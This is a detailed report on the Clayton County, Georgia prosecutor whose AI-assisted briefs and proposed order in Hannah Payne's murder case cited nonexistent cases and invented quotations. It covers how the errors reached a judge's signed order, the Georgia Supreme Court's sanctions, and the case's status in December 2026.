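# The Clayton County, Georgia prosecutor whose AI-written filings cited nonexistent cases

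## The murder case and the legal terms it turns on

In March 2026 Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, Georgia, admitted that she had used AI to draft court filings against Hannah Payne. Payne was serving a life sentence for murder and had asked for a new trial. Some of the court decisions Leslie cited do not exist, and others do not say what she claimed. The episode drew attention because the errors came from a prosecutor in a murder case and because the trial judge had signed an order containing many of them. The Georgia Supreme Court cancelled that order on May 5 in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026).

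An assistant district attorney is a lawyer who works for a county's elected district attorney and prosecutes cases for the State. Leslie handled appeals for the Clayton County office and took up Payne's case after other prosecutors had won the conviction.

### The shooting and the trial

On May 7, 2019, Kenneth Herring, 62, ran a red light in his pickup truck in Clayton County, just south of Atlanta, and hit a semi-truck. Payne, then 21, was not involved in the collision but saw it, pulled over and called 911. Herring stayed for 15 to 20 minutes, according to testimony reported in Law&Crime's *Woman found guilty of murder after citizen's arrest gone horribly wrong* (2023), and then drove away. Payne followed him in her Jeep for about a mile, according to Silva's *Woman found guilty of fatally shooting man who left Clayton crash scene* (2023), and blocked his truck at an intersection. A confrontation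 followed at the driver's window. Herring, who was unarmed, died of a single shot from Payne's handgun.

Witnesses at the crash scene disagreed about what was wrong with Herring. Terry Robinson, a state corrections officer who had stopped to help, testified that Herring looked dazed and seemed to be having a diabetic episode. Payne testified that Robinson had called Herring inebriated. She told the 911 dispatcher that Herring was drunk and that "he is going to cause an accident". The dispatcher told her not to go after him, but she did. Payne also said that Robinson had motioned for her to follow the truck. Robinson denied this and said he had only told people to photograph the license plate.

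At trial, the prosecution presented Payne as a vigilante. Several eyewitnesses testified that she cut Herring off, cursed at him, punched him through the window and ordered him out at gunpoint before the shot. Payne told the jury that Herring had grabbed her and pulled her into the truck, that she drew the gun to make him let go, and that it went off when he grabbed the hand holding it. On cross-examination, she admitted that she had never seen him with a weapon. She had also told a detective that her finger was on the trigger. A DNA analyst could not say whether Herring had touched the gun.

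The most detailed summary of this testimony is in the draft order that Leslie wrote for the judge, which is attached to the *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney* (Clayton County District Attorney's Office, 2026). The summary is therefore the State's selection of the evidence, though press reports from the trial match it on the main points.

On December 12, 2023, a Clayton County jury deliberated for about 90 minutes and found Payne guilty on all eight counts: malice murder (roughly, an intentional killing), two counts of felony murder (causing a death while committing another felony), aggravated assault, false imprisonment and three firearm counts. Three days later, Judge Jewel C. Scott sentenced her to life in prison with the possibility of parole, plus 13 years. The district attorney, Tasha Mosley, said Payne would have to serve at least 43 years (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Hannah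 Payne sentenced to life for murder of man during citizen's arrest*).

### What Payne asked for afterwards

Eleven days after she was sentenced, Payne filed a motion for new trial, which asks the trial court to set aside the verdict and try the case again. Her amended motion of March 2025 raised five grounds. Two were that the jury had not been instructed on citizen's arrest or on defence of others. Two more were that her trial lawyer, Matt Tucker, had failed to call material witnesses and had not argued that Herring might have fled because he had drugs in the truck. The fifth was that the judge had barred questions about a detective's drug use and dismissal from the police. By the August 2025 hearing, according to Leslie's draft, only the two missing instructions were still being argued.

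A jury instruction is the judge's statement of the law that jurors must apply. The judge instructed Payne's jurors on accident and on justification, the general heading that includes self-defence, but not on citizen's arrest, so nobody told them that the law might have entitled Payne to stop Herring. That could have mattered a good deal, because a person who starts a fight generally loses the right to claim self-defence, and the State argued that Payne started this one. If blocking the truck was a lawful arrest, a juror had some reason not to see it as aggression.

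Georgia's citizen's arrest law dated from 1863. It let a private person arrest someone for an offence committed in the arresting person's presence or within their immediate knowledge, according to Stanford Law School's *Survey on Citizens Arrest Laws* (2022). If the offence was a felony and the offender was escaping, reasonable and probable grounds of suspicion were enough. The legislature repealed the law in 2021, after the men who killed Ahmaud Arbery had relied on it in their defence. Payne argues that it still covers her because the shooting happened two years before the repeal, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Supreme Court hears oral arguments in Hannah Payne appeal*. A separate rule, defence of others, permits force that a person reasonably believes necessary to protect a third party from imminent unlawful force. Payne's lawyers say the third parties were the other drivers whom Herring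 might have hit.

The State argued that the evidence supported neither instruction. At a March 2026 hearing covered by Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026), Leslie told the justices that the law does not allow a citizen to "chase, block, strike, and fatally shoot an unarmed, non-aggressive motorist". She also stressed in her written argument that Payne had seen no felony. That point is weaker than it looks, because the old statute required a felony only for arrests on suspicion, and Payne had watched Herring run a red light, hit a truck and leave. The objection about force is harder to answer, because even a lawful citizen's arrest allowed only reasonable force.

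### The Strickland test

Tucker, the trial lawyer, had not asked for the missing instructions, so Payne could not win just by showing that they would have been proper. Her main claim was ineffective assistance of counsel, meaning that Tucker's errors were serious enough to violate her constitutional right to a lawyer and to affect the result. Under *Strickland v. Washington*, a 1984 United States Supreme Court decision, a defendant making this claim must show both deficient performance and prejudice. A lawyer's performance is deficient if it falls below an objective standard of reasonableness. Prejudice is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors. That probability can be less than an even chance, but it must be large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

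The first part depends largely on whether Tucker made a choice or a mistake, because courts defer heavily to a trial lawyer's tactical decisions. Andrew Fleischman, who represents Payne on appeal, argued that Tucker's omission was not tactical, because he had not researched the law and wrongly thought that defence of others applied only to people the defendant knew. Tucker, however, testified at the 2025 hearing that the evidence supported neither instruction, and he told WSB-TV that he had not expected a citizen's arrest defence to succeed. Justice Charles Bethel raised a difficulty for Payne at oral argument, saying that even if an instruction was available on request, a lawyer may not have been ineffective for leaving it out.

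Prejudice may be the harder point to prove. The State called its evidence overwhelming, and several bystanders had described Payne as the attacker. Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked why there would be prejudice even if Tucker had performed badly. Fleischman replied that Tucker's misunderstanding had determined the outcome, because it left Payne with a defence that barely fitted what she had done.

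A judge can settle almost none of this from *Strickland* alone. Earlier decisions establish how soon after an offence a citizen's arrest must take place, how much evidence entitles a defendant to the instruction, and whether a general instruction on justification is an adequate substitute. They also show how courts have treated similar omissions by other lawyers. In one case, summarised in Justia's *Hood v. Georgia*, a man convicted of felony murder also complained that his lawyer had failed to request certain instructions, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

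Authority is the legal term for the decisions, statutes and rules that lawyers cite to support a claim. Georgia Supreme Court rulings bind every trial judge in the state, so a single ruling can settle a disputed legal point, and an invented ruling appears able to do the same.

### From the verdict to the state Supreme Court

After a murder conviction in Georgia, the trial judge sentences the defendant, who then moves for a new trial in the same court. Often a new lawyer takes over and amends the motion. If the judge denies it after a hearing, the defendant files a notice of appeal. The process can be slow. In a Gwinnett County murder case (opinion on Justia, 2015), the defendant, Pena, filed his motion four days after his sentence in October 2012, new counsel amended it in March 2014, and the judge denied it that May. In Payne's case, 21 months passed between the sentence and the denial.

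The change of lawyer matters for ineffective-assistance claims because trial lawyers can't reasonably be expected to argue their own incompetence. The claim also needs evidence, usually testimony from the trial lawyer explaining his decisions. A murder defendant named Clark had no chance to raise such a claim before reaching the Georgia Supreme Court, so the justices sent the case back for a hearing, in an opinion available on FindLaw.

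Most Georgia criminal appeals go to the Court of Appeals, but murder appeals go directly to the state Supreme Court. The Georgia constitution gives the Supreme Court every case in which a death sentence "could be imposed", and the Court of Appeals explained in *James Hundley v. State* (2014) that this includes murder cases whatever sentence the defendant received.

The trial judge's ruling on the motion is therefore unusually important. Georgia law lets the judge act as a "thirteenth juror", who may reweigh the evidence and order a new trial even if the evidence was legally sufficient to convict. The justices cannot do this on appeal, and they generally accept the trial judge's findings of fact, including whether a lawyer's omission was deliberate.

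A proposed order is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes in the court's voice for the judge to edit or sign. Busy trial courts commonly ask the winning side for one. In Leslie's draft for the Payne case, "this Court" declined to sit as a thirteenth juror, so a prosecutor wrote the passage in which the judge would decline to use her discretionary power to help the defendant. Once a judge signs a proposed order, its reasoning and citations become the court's.

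### Reading a citation, and the ways it can be false

A case citation gives the location of a decision in a set of published volumes. In "294 Ga. 791 (2014)", 294 is the volume, "Ga." stands for the Georgia Reports, the official series of the state Supreme Court's decisions, 791 is the page on which the decision begins, and 2014 is the year it was decided. OpenJurist's *294 Ga*, a table of contents for that volume, lists *Hamm v. State* at page 791 and the next case, *Wright v. State*, at page 798. Leslie cited *Hamm* as "294 Ga. 791, 795", where 795 is a specific page within the opinion. The case name is also needed because short decisions can share a page, as do two that begin on page 440 of the same volume. "Ga. App." marks the reports of the Court of Appeals, and "U.S." those of the United States Supreme Court.

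The regularity of this format helps explain how AI software gets citations wrong. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and many AI research tools, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its training text includes a great many citations, and their pattern is easy to learn. But the volume and page numbers for any given case are arbitrary, and a model tends to retain them only for frequently cited decisions, such as *Strickland*. When a user asks for a Georgia case on some narrow point, the model can fill each slot with something plausible (a common surname, "v. State", a volume number from about the right period) and produce a citation to a decision that no court ever issued. Prediction alone does not involve looking the case up. Some products add a search of a legal database, which reduces the problem, though the model may still misdescribe a real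 case that the search finds. False content presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. Leslie did not name the tool she used in her affidavit. She said that its results mixed accurate citations and correct summaries with fictitious cases, and that she took the accurate results as a sign that the rest were reliable.

A nonexistent citation is a citation to a court decision that was never issued. Leslie's draft cited a nonexistent case, *Harbuck v. State*, 288 Ga. 768 (2011), for the rule that a citizen's arrest must happen immediately and without delay. That rule would hurt the case of someone who had first driven a mile. A misattributed citation points to a real decision that does not support the claim. For example, Leslie cited *Hamm* to show that a lawyer is not ineffective for failing to request an instruction that the evidence does not support, but the Georgia Supreme Court found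 that *Hamm* does not establish this. The legal claim may still be correct, and other decisions may support it.

The two errors call for different checks. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in about a minute that a cited case does not exist. *Hamm* would pass that check because its volume, page and year are correct, and only someone who reads the opinion will find the mistake. A quick lookup also misses invented quotations. Leslie's draft quoted a sentence about justification and attributed it to *Manzano v. State*, a real case whose opinion does not contain it. False citation is the general term for all of these errors.

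In her affidavit to correct the record, Leslie listed *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004), among the decisions that did not support her argument, as though it were a real case cited for the wrong point. The justices looked for it and concluded that it "appears not to exist at all".

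## How false citations passed from a prosecutor's brief into a judge's order

Leslie first cited *Bryant* on May 2, 2025, in a brief opposing Payne's motion for a new trial. She cited it again in the proposed order she sent to the trial judge in August, and in September Judge Scott signed an order that contained it. The citation had been in the case for most of a year when the justices tried to find *Bryant*. Other false citations passed into the judge's order the same way. Judges around the country had already disciplined lawyers for AI errors in their own filings, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026), but in Payne's case the errors had reached a ruling.

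### From the first brief to the signed order

Most of the detail about how the citations reached the order comes from Leslie herself. The justices ordered her to explain, and on March 27, 2026 she filed a sworn affidavit, along with her proposed order and the email she had sent with it. All three are attached to the Clayton County District Attorney's Office's supplemental brief. Leslie had an obvious interest in how her conduct was seen, but the proposed order and the email confirm the main steps of her account.

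Leslie's May 2 brief was a reply to Payne's amended motion. She wrote in the affidavit that she had combined ordinary case research with AI tools to find more decisions on ineffective assistance, justification, citizen's arrest and defence of others. The results looked like legitimate citations, and she put some into the brief without checking them.

Leslie filed two more briefs in August. The first was an amended reply, which she dated August 8 in her affidavit and August 5 in her proposed order, so it is unclear whether Judge Scott had it before the hearing on August 6. She used AI again for this brief. Some of the earlier citations disappeared, which she attributed to "variations in research methods and formats", and new misattributed ones appeared. The hearing took place over Zoom on a poor connection, and the judge let the State add to its arguments afterwards. Leslie did so in the second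 brief, on August 19. By her account, the AI tools gave her valid new citations, but she also reused some unsupported ones from her earlier briefs, and these went into the proposed order too.

Leslie used AI for three briefs over three and a half months, so a single bad chatbot session can't explain what happened. Once a false citation was in her files, she could also copy it from one document to the next without using AI.

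After the hearing, on a date Leslie was unsure of, the trial court told her to prepare a proposed order. At 3:06 p.m. on August 28, she emailed a 37-page draft to Judge Scott and the judge's staff attorney and copied Fleischman, Payne's lawyer. The staff attorney confirmed receipt about ten minutes later.

Parts of the draft depended heavily on false citations. One disputed point was whether a general instruction on justification can adequately replace one on citizen's arrest. Leslie wrote that it can, and she relied on quotations from three decisions, *Manzano v. State*, *Durden v. State* and *Lang v. State*. The decisions are real, but all three quotations are invented. The one attributed to *Durden* approved a trial judge's choice to give the justification instruction instead of the citizen's arrest one, because judges need not give "redundant instructions". Leslie also cited two nonexistent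 cases, *Jones v. State* and *Hughes v. State*, to show that Georgia courts find no prejudice when the missing instruction lacked support. Another nonexistent case, *Reynolds v. State*, mattered less because Leslie cited it as the decision in which Georgia courts adopted the *Strickland* test, which binds them anyway.

Judge Scott's 33-page order is dated September 11, and the court filed it on September 12. It includes a note that Leslie prepared it and that the court reviewed and edited it. Leslie found revisions on more than 20 pages. She did not make clear whether her page numbers refer to the draft or to the signed order, but either way they include the page that cites *Harbuck*, *Jones* and *Hughes*, three nonexistent cases that remained after the editing.

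Payne appealed. On December 16, 2025, Leslie filed the State's brief in the Georgia Supreme Court, and it contained further false citations.

### The exchange at oral argument

The justices heard the appeal on March 18, 2026. After both sides had finished, Chief Justice Peterson told Leslie that he "unfortunately" needed to ask about one more thing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026). He said the order denying Payne a new trial contained at least five citations to cases that don't exist and at least five more to cases that did not support the point, "including three quotations that don't exist".

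Peterson said he understood that Leslie had prepared the order, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), and he asked whether the citations had been in the version she submitted. The Georgia Supreme Court quoted her reply in a footnote to its opinion: "No, your honor, I do not believe so, they were not." She added that the order she prepared had then been revised. If that was right, the false citations must have come from the judge's chambers. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in Leslie's first brief against the motion, which she had filed months before the order existed. Leslie said she was not aware of that and offered to look into it.

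Nine days later, Leslie gave a quite different account in a sworn affidavit. She went through the citations one by one and wrote that her AI research had produced them while she was preparing the proposed order. She was right that the court had revised her draft, though WSB-TV reported that her boss, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, disputed even that. But the draft attached to Leslie's affidavit already contains every citation the justices had asked about, so the court's revisions did not introduce the false ones.

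It is harder to say whether Leslie lied to the justices. Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, which forbids false statements of law or fact, and a knowing falsehood is much more serious than a mistake. Peterson had asked her without warning about a long document she had sent almost seven months earlier. A lawyer who never checked her citations in August might not have known in March which of them were bad, but she could have said that she didn't know. Instead, Leslie began with "I do not believe so" and then gave a flat denial. Her affidavit doesn't settle the question, because in it she explained how the citations got into her draft but not why she had told the justices they weren't there.

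*Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), a March 21 post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, soon let anyone check her answer by linking to both the proposed order and the signed one.

The justices had already ordered the State on March 20 to explain how nine false citations got into Judge Scott's ruling, and to hand over the proposed order and all its communications with the trial court about that order. The Atlanta newspaper reported a ten-day deadline, WSB-TV's *How did ‘phantom cases’ end up in murder case* gave the date as April 2, and Leslie filed before both.

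Some coverage credits Payne's lawyers with the discovery. In *Atlanta Prosecutor Repeatedly Cites Non-Existent Cases To Avoid Murder Retrial*, Above the Law thanked them for calling out the misconduct but pointed to no filing in which they did so, and in all the accounts of the hearing, Peterson raised the subject. Fleischman told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution afterwards that there was "no question" AI was responsible, a view he reached after looking more closely at the State's filings. He had received the proposed order two weeks before Judge Scott signed it. No public record shows that he or his co-counsel, Brian Steel, flagged a false citation before the justices did.

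### How many false citations there were

Published figures range from nine to 21, mostly because people were counting different documents. Four lists are involved.

| Who identified them | Where they appeared | Entries | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The justices, March 20 | Signed order | 9 | *Reynolds*, *Harbuck*, *Jones* (283 Ga. 155), *Hughes*, *Manzano*, *Durden*, *Lang*, *Nelson*, *Davis* (269 Ga. 276) |
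| Leslie, March 27 | Three trial-court briefs | 12 | *Bryant*, *Rumph* (twice), *Reed*, *Davis* (285 Ga. 343), *Martin*, *Prayor*, *Patel*, *Carter*, *Chapman*, *Poole*, *Mahan* |
| Leslie, March 27 | Appellate brief | 9 | *Smith v. Francis*, *Mullins*, *Johnson*, *Mahan*, *Wainwright*, *Smith v. State*, *Jones* (296 Ga. 561), *Overstreet*, *Humphrey* |
| The justices, May 5 | Trial-court briefing and signed order | 1 | *Hamm* |

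Of the nine citations the justices listed on March 20, four are to cases that do not exist (*Reynolds*, *Harbuck*, *Jones* and *Hughes*). Three are to real decisions but include invented quotations, and two are to real decisions (*Nelson* and *Davis*) that do not support the points for which Leslie cited them.

At oral argument, however, Peterson had counted at least ten. He was probably counting citations, while the later order gives the number of cases. *Reynolds* appears on two pages of the signed order. If it counts twice, there are five citations to nonexistent cases and five to real cases that Leslie misquoted or misused, which matches what Peterson said.

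Leslie then identified twelve more entries in her trial-court briefs: four from May, seven from the amended reply and one from August 19. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reported the nine and the twelve together, which gives the figure of 21. That figure slightly overstates the number of decisions, because Leslie listed *Rumph v. State* under two briefs.

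The order that Judge Scott signed contains at least eleven false authorities. These include the nine from March 20 and two more, *Bryant* and *Hamm*, that the Georgia Supreme Court identified in the second footnote of its opinion. *Bryant* was already among Leslie's twelve, so it does not change the overall total of 21. Leslie had missed *Hamm*, which the justices also found in the State's trial-court briefing, and it raises the total to 22.

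The real number is at least eleven and probably higher. Leslie's draft order cites seven more decisions from her trial-court briefs that she later disowned, including *Reed*, *Rumph* and *Mahan*, and another three that she withdrew from the appellate brief. These ten can't simply be added to the total, because a decision that fails to support one point may support another, and the judge's edits may have removed some of them. But Leslie conceded that unsupported citations from her earlier briefs had ended up in the proposed order, and the justices never claimed that their list was complete.

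The nine citations that Leslie withdrew were in her appellate brief of December 16, and none of them is among the nine in the March 20 order. The matching numbers have caused some confusion. WSB-TV mistakenly reported that the State had revised the proposed order to remove the nonexistent citations, and Law360 that Leslie had asked for them to be struck from her draft. Judge Scott's order remained unchanged until the justices vacated it in May.

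Leslie also described the nine withdrawn citations collectively, as unsupported, nonexistent "and/or" misquoted, so her brief does not show how many of the cases are real. The four lists together contain 29 different decisions.

### What Leslie admitted and what she promised

Leslie admitted that she had used AI for the three trial-court briefs and the proposed order, and that she had not independently verified the citations it gave her. She wrote that she alone was responsible and denied intending to mislead either court. She said she had practiced for more than 22 years without discipline.

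The justices wrote that Leslie had used AI "to draft" the filings, but she described using it only for research, in which the tools suggested cases and she added them to her text. The difference matters for the three invented quotations. A lawyer who uses AI only to find cases would normally copy quotations from the opinions themselves, but Leslie must have taken these from the AI output or from text it had written for her.

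She said she had wanted to give the judge a fuller account of the law. It is believable that she trusted the results at first, but that trust explains the whole episode less convincingly, because she had months to look up cases she kept citing, and opening *Manzano* once would have exposed the invented quotation.

In her affidavit, Leslie explained the proposed order and the trial-court briefs in detail but did not say how the false citations got into the appellate brief. Four of the nine were already in her draft order, so she may have carried them over, but the other five were not in it.

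Nobody has publicly named the AI tool. Leslie sometimes wrote "tools" and sometimes "the AI tool", so it is unclear whether there was more than one. The Initial Report's *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026), an anonymous chronology of the case, found no name in the opinion or in the press coverage it reviewed. If the tool was a legal research product connected to a database of real decisions, the case would raise questions about that product as well as about Leslie.

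Leslie promised three safeguards. She would look up every citation in a recognised legal database before adding it to a draft, and check each quotation, page reference and case description against the opinion. Where practicable, another lawyer or a qualified member of staff would review the citations before she filed a brief or proposed order. Together, the first two checks should catch every kind of false citation. The third is weaker because "where practicable" lets an overworked office skip it.

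Besides making errors about *Bryant* and *Hamm* in her affidavit, Leslie seems to have got the citation for *Hughes* wrong. In her draft order she cited it as 269 Ga. App. 242 (2004), but in the affidavit she gave it the same volume, page and year as *Jones*. *Hughes* does not exist, so neither citation could be correct, but the mismatch suggests that she was still not comparing her citations carefully, even in a document about her failure to do so.

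In the supplemental brief, Leslie argued that withdrawing the nine authorities affected neither the State's arguments nor the correctness of Judge Scott's ruling. She restated the case against Payne in about four pages. The only court decision she cited there was *Strickland*, and the rest of her legal support came from the statutes on citizen's arrest and defence of others.

The admission dates from March 27, and coverage continued well into April. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, published on April 3, 2026, describes the "awkward scene" in the Georgia Supreme Court in March, a month after a similar one in Nebraska.

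### The dispute over the State's communications with the judge

Payne's lawyers thought the State's answer was incomplete and went back to the justices the same day. *Appellant’s Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (Fleischman and Steel, 2026) pointed out that the March 20 order had called for "all communication" between the State's lawyers and the trial court about the proposed order, including any request for it. Leslie had produced the draft, her email, the delivery notices and the staff attorney's acknowledgement, but no written request from the court. She couldn't date the request, so it may have been oral.

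The defence was concerned by a news report that Mosley had apologised to the trial court for what Leslie told the justices at oral argument. Fleischman and Steel argued that the apology would appear to count as a communication about the proposed order. They had asked Mosley about it before filing the motion, and she confirmed by email that she had apologised but said she "did not talk about the facts or anything of the case". In her view an apology was not substantive, and the justices had asked only for Leslie's emails with the judge.

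Mosley's reading of the order is hard to reconcile with its wording, which covered all communication by the State's lawyers with no exception for anything they considered unimportant. The communications mattered to the defence because lawyers are not normally supposed to talk to a judge about a pending case without the other side, and Judge Scott might have to rule on Payne's motion again. Fleischman and Steel did not accuse anyone of an improper contact and asked only for the complete record.

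They also told the justices that the State had not served them with a copy of its March 27 filing and that they had obtained one themselves. Leslie had signed a certificate that she had sent copies to both of them by first-class mail that day. Both statements could be true, because a letter posted on March 27 would not have arrived before the defence filed its motion that same day. But Leslie had emailed the proposed order to Fleischman seven months earlier and could have emailed this filing too.

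On May 5, the justices vacated Judge Scott's order, sanctioned Leslie and granted the defence motion. They directed the State to hand over any "letter, email, or other written communication" from the district attorney to the trial court about the proposed order, and specifically mentioned an apology. If Mosley apologised only in person or by telephone, the State may have nothing to hand over.

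## What the Georgia Supreme Court ordered and where the murder case stands

On May 5, the Georgia Supreme Court admonished Leslie and her office, suspended Leslie, cancelled Judge Scott's order and granted the defence motion. The dispute over Mosley's apology was the smallest matter it settled. Justice Benjamin Land wrote the opinion in five numbered parts. The first explained what had happened and what gave the justices power to act, and the other four contained the rulings. Justices Shawn LaGrua and Verda Colvin objected to the admonishment of the district attorney, but the suspension and the cancellation were unanimous.

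### The power the justices relied on

Land wrote that the court has no rule against lawyers using AI responsibly. He wrote that Leslie broke the rules by citing cases that do not exist or do not support her points, and that she would have broken them even if a careless human assistant had supplied the citations. Land relied on Supreme Court Rule 7, which requires lawyers to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy. He wrote that the rule also lets the justices sanction lawyers who violate the court's rules.

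The passage Land quoted from Rule 7 concerns filings in the Supreme Court itself, so it covers Leslie's appellate brief but not her three trial-court briefs or the proposed order. Land also invoked two broader powers. One was inherent authority, which lets every court control its own proceedings without a statute. The other was section 15-1-3(4) of the Official Code of Georgia Annotated (OCGA), which lets a court control the conduct of its officers, including lawyers, and of other people connected with a case before it. Land did not say which power supported each order, but the two broader ones probably explain how the justices could admonish Leslie for her trial-court filings as well.

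The majority based the sanctions on Leslie's failure to verify the citations and on how many were false. It did not find that she had lied. Land quoted her denial at oral argument in a footnote, without comment. LaGrua wrote in her partial dissent that Leslie had violated her duty of candour, but the majority never mentioned that duty. Whether Leslie knowingly misled the justices therefore remains an open question for anyone else who investigates her.

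### What happened to Leslie

An admonishment is a formal rebuke with no further penalty. The justices admonished Leslie and the Clayton County District Attorney's Office. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reported that they had admonished Mosley herself, and the two dissenters understood it the same way. Land rejected that reading in a footnote, writing that the justices had admonished the office, because Leslie had filed on its behalf, and not Mosley individually. The state Attorney General's Office also represented the State in the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026), but the justices did not admonish it.

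The Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months but took no action against her law license. Because murder appeals go straight to that court, she lost the most serious part of an appellate prosecutor's work. The justices did not bar her from arguing other criminal appeals in the Court of Appeals or from appearing before trial judges, including Judge Scott.

The six months ended in early November 2026, but Leslie's right to appear did not return automatically. She first had to complete 12 hours of legal education, with sessions on ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI in the legal system, on top of the hours every active Georgia lawyer must take. She then had to file a petition for reinstatement showing that she had complied. The justices set no deadline for the petition, so the suspension lasts until she files one and they accept it. As of December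 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported that she had filed one.

Mosley had already disciplined Leslie. In a March 27 letter to Chief Justice Peterson, Mosley (2026) listed a suspension, a performance plan, a "loss of privileges" and a grievance with the State Bar of Georgia, which licenses the state's lawyers. The suspension was from Leslie's job at the district attorney's office, and Mosley did not say how long it would last. Law360 reported it five weeks before the justices imposed their own suspension. The performance plan suggests that Mosley expected Leslie to come back to work.

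The grievance could have more serious consequences than either suspension, because bar proceedings can end in the loss of a license. Land wrote in a footnote that the court's sanctions were specific to this case and did not affect any proceedings by the State Bar or the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates complaints against judges. No outcome of the grievance has become public.

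The justices objected to Leslie's unchecked citations and expressly allowed responsible use of AI, so the headline of the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* gives the wrong reason for the suspension. Payne's trial ended in December 2023 and Leslie filed the first of these briefs in May 2025, so the jurors who convicted Payne never saw anything that Leslie's AI tool produced. The article wrongly places the filings "during a murder trial".

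### What the justices told the trial court to do

Land vacated Judge Scott's order denying Payne a new trial because it contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations". He did not say that the denial itself was wrong. Appeals courts usually vacate a ruling because the judge misapplied the law or overlooked something important. Land cited no rule or earlier decision for vacating the order over its citations, although setting aside lower-court rulings is an ordinary power of an appeals court. Leslie had asked the justices to disregard the bad citations and uphold the denial, but they declined without discussing her argument.

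Land complained about the time lost to the false citations, but he gave the order's contents as his reason for cancelling it. WSB-TV (2026) instead reported that the justices sent the case back because the false citations had "sidetracked" them from the merits of the appeal.

The trial court must now issue a new order on Payne's motion with no fictitious or misattributed citations. Taken literally, that requirement rules out even an honest misreading of a real case. The justices also barred lawyers for either party from preparing the order, so the judge and her staff must write it. Both sides can still file briefs and argue. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution therefore slightly overstated the restriction when it described the ruling as being redone without help from the lawyers.

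The drafting ban also applies to Payne's lawyers, although nobody had accused them of citing false cases. Including them makes practical sense because letting the other side see a draft had already failed as a safeguard. Fleischman told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If the judge changes her mind and grants a new trial, she can't ask the defence to write the order, as a busy judge otherwise might.

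The justices did not set a deadline, require a new hearing or new briefs, or strike Leslie's three trial-court briefs, any of which might have helped. Unless the State has replaced those briefs, they remain its written argument before the judge. Leslie's affidavit is not a fully reliable guide to what is wrong with them, given her errors about *Hamm* and *Bryant*, so the judge will have to check every citation she takes from the briefs.

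The justices also did not reassign the case to a different judge. Land referred only to "the trial court", and the Atlanta newspaper took this to mean that Judge Scott would redo her own ruling. This is normal, and no outlet has reported that another judge took over. Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that a federal appeals court went further in October 2026, when it vacated an injunction in a Mississippi case and sent the case to a different judge.

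The justices granted the defence motion in the last part of the opinion. The motion needed no new legal basis because it only asked them to clarify and enforce their own March 20 order. Any written apology from Mosley to the trial court is separate from her March 27 letter, which she sent to the justices and copied to Fleischman. The justices did not find that any contact was improper, and Fleischman and Steel had not asked for such a finding.

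### What the justices did not decide

Payne's conviction and life sentence are still in force. The justices cancelled the ruling that denied her a new trial, so her motion for one is pending again, as it was before September 2025. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Supreme Court vacates Hannah Payne ruling tied to AI errors* (2026) described this correctly, but Atlanta Black Star's *‘Nonexistent’* (2026) claimed in its headline that Payne "May Walk Free Because of AI". The opinion does not release her or bring her close to release. To go free through this motion, she would have to win a new trial, keep it if the State appealed, and then either be acquitted or have the State drop or reduce the charges.

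The justices did not rule on ineffective assistance of counsel, including whether Tucker, the trial lawyer, had performed badly or whether the jury might have decided differently with the missing instructions. Their questions in March are a poor guide to how they would have ruled. Court TV reported an exchange in which Justice Bethel pressed Leslie to explain why the citizen's arrest instruction was unavailable as a matter of law. He mentioned "slight evidence", the low threshold at which a Georgia defendant becomes entitled to an instruction, but he also doubted that Tucker had been ineffective for not requesting this one.

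That threshold matters for the next ruling because the State also relied on a lack of evidence to argue that Payne had suffered no prejudice. In the Clayton County District Attorney's Office's supplemental brief, Leslie argued that even if Tucker should have asked for the instructions, their absence could not have mattered because no evidence supported either one. If the judge finds slight evidence for either defence, this argument fails for that defence. The State would still have its stronger argument, that several eyewitnesses saw Payne attack an unarmed man and that the jury would have convicted her anyway.

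Payne could also win without proving that Tucker was incompetent. According to Leslie's draft order, Payne also argued that the missing instructions were plain error by the trial court. Plain error is a mistake so obvious that a court can correct it even though the defence lawyer did not object. Payne would still have to show that the error probably affected the verdict. Judge Scott would be reviewing her own conduct of the trial, and a new finding about Tucker's tactics or his testimony might not settle the question.

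The judge must also decide how to treat the other points the vacated order covered. A careful judge would at least record whether Payne had abandoned the three grounds in her amended motion that did not concern the missing instructions. The court's refusal to act as a thirteenth juror also no longer has any force, so if Payne's motion properly raised the weight of the evidence, the judge can consider it again and rule in her own words.

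### Where the case stands in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, seven months after the justices sent the case back, no news outlet had reported a new ruling on Payne's motion. The most recent coverage, WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026), dates from October 7 and covers a disclosure rule in another county, mentioning Payne's case only as background. A second denial could have gone unreported, but local news outlets would almost certainly have reported an order granting a new trial.

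Payne has been in prison throughout. She first asked for a new trial in December 2023. The clerk filed Judge Scott's order on September 12, 2025, and the justices vacated it on May 5, 2026. Unless the judge has since ruled without the press noticing, Payne still had no valid answer as of December 5, 2026, almost three years after her request. Fleischman told the Atlanta newspaper in May that Payne might spend "months or years more in prison" waiting for one.

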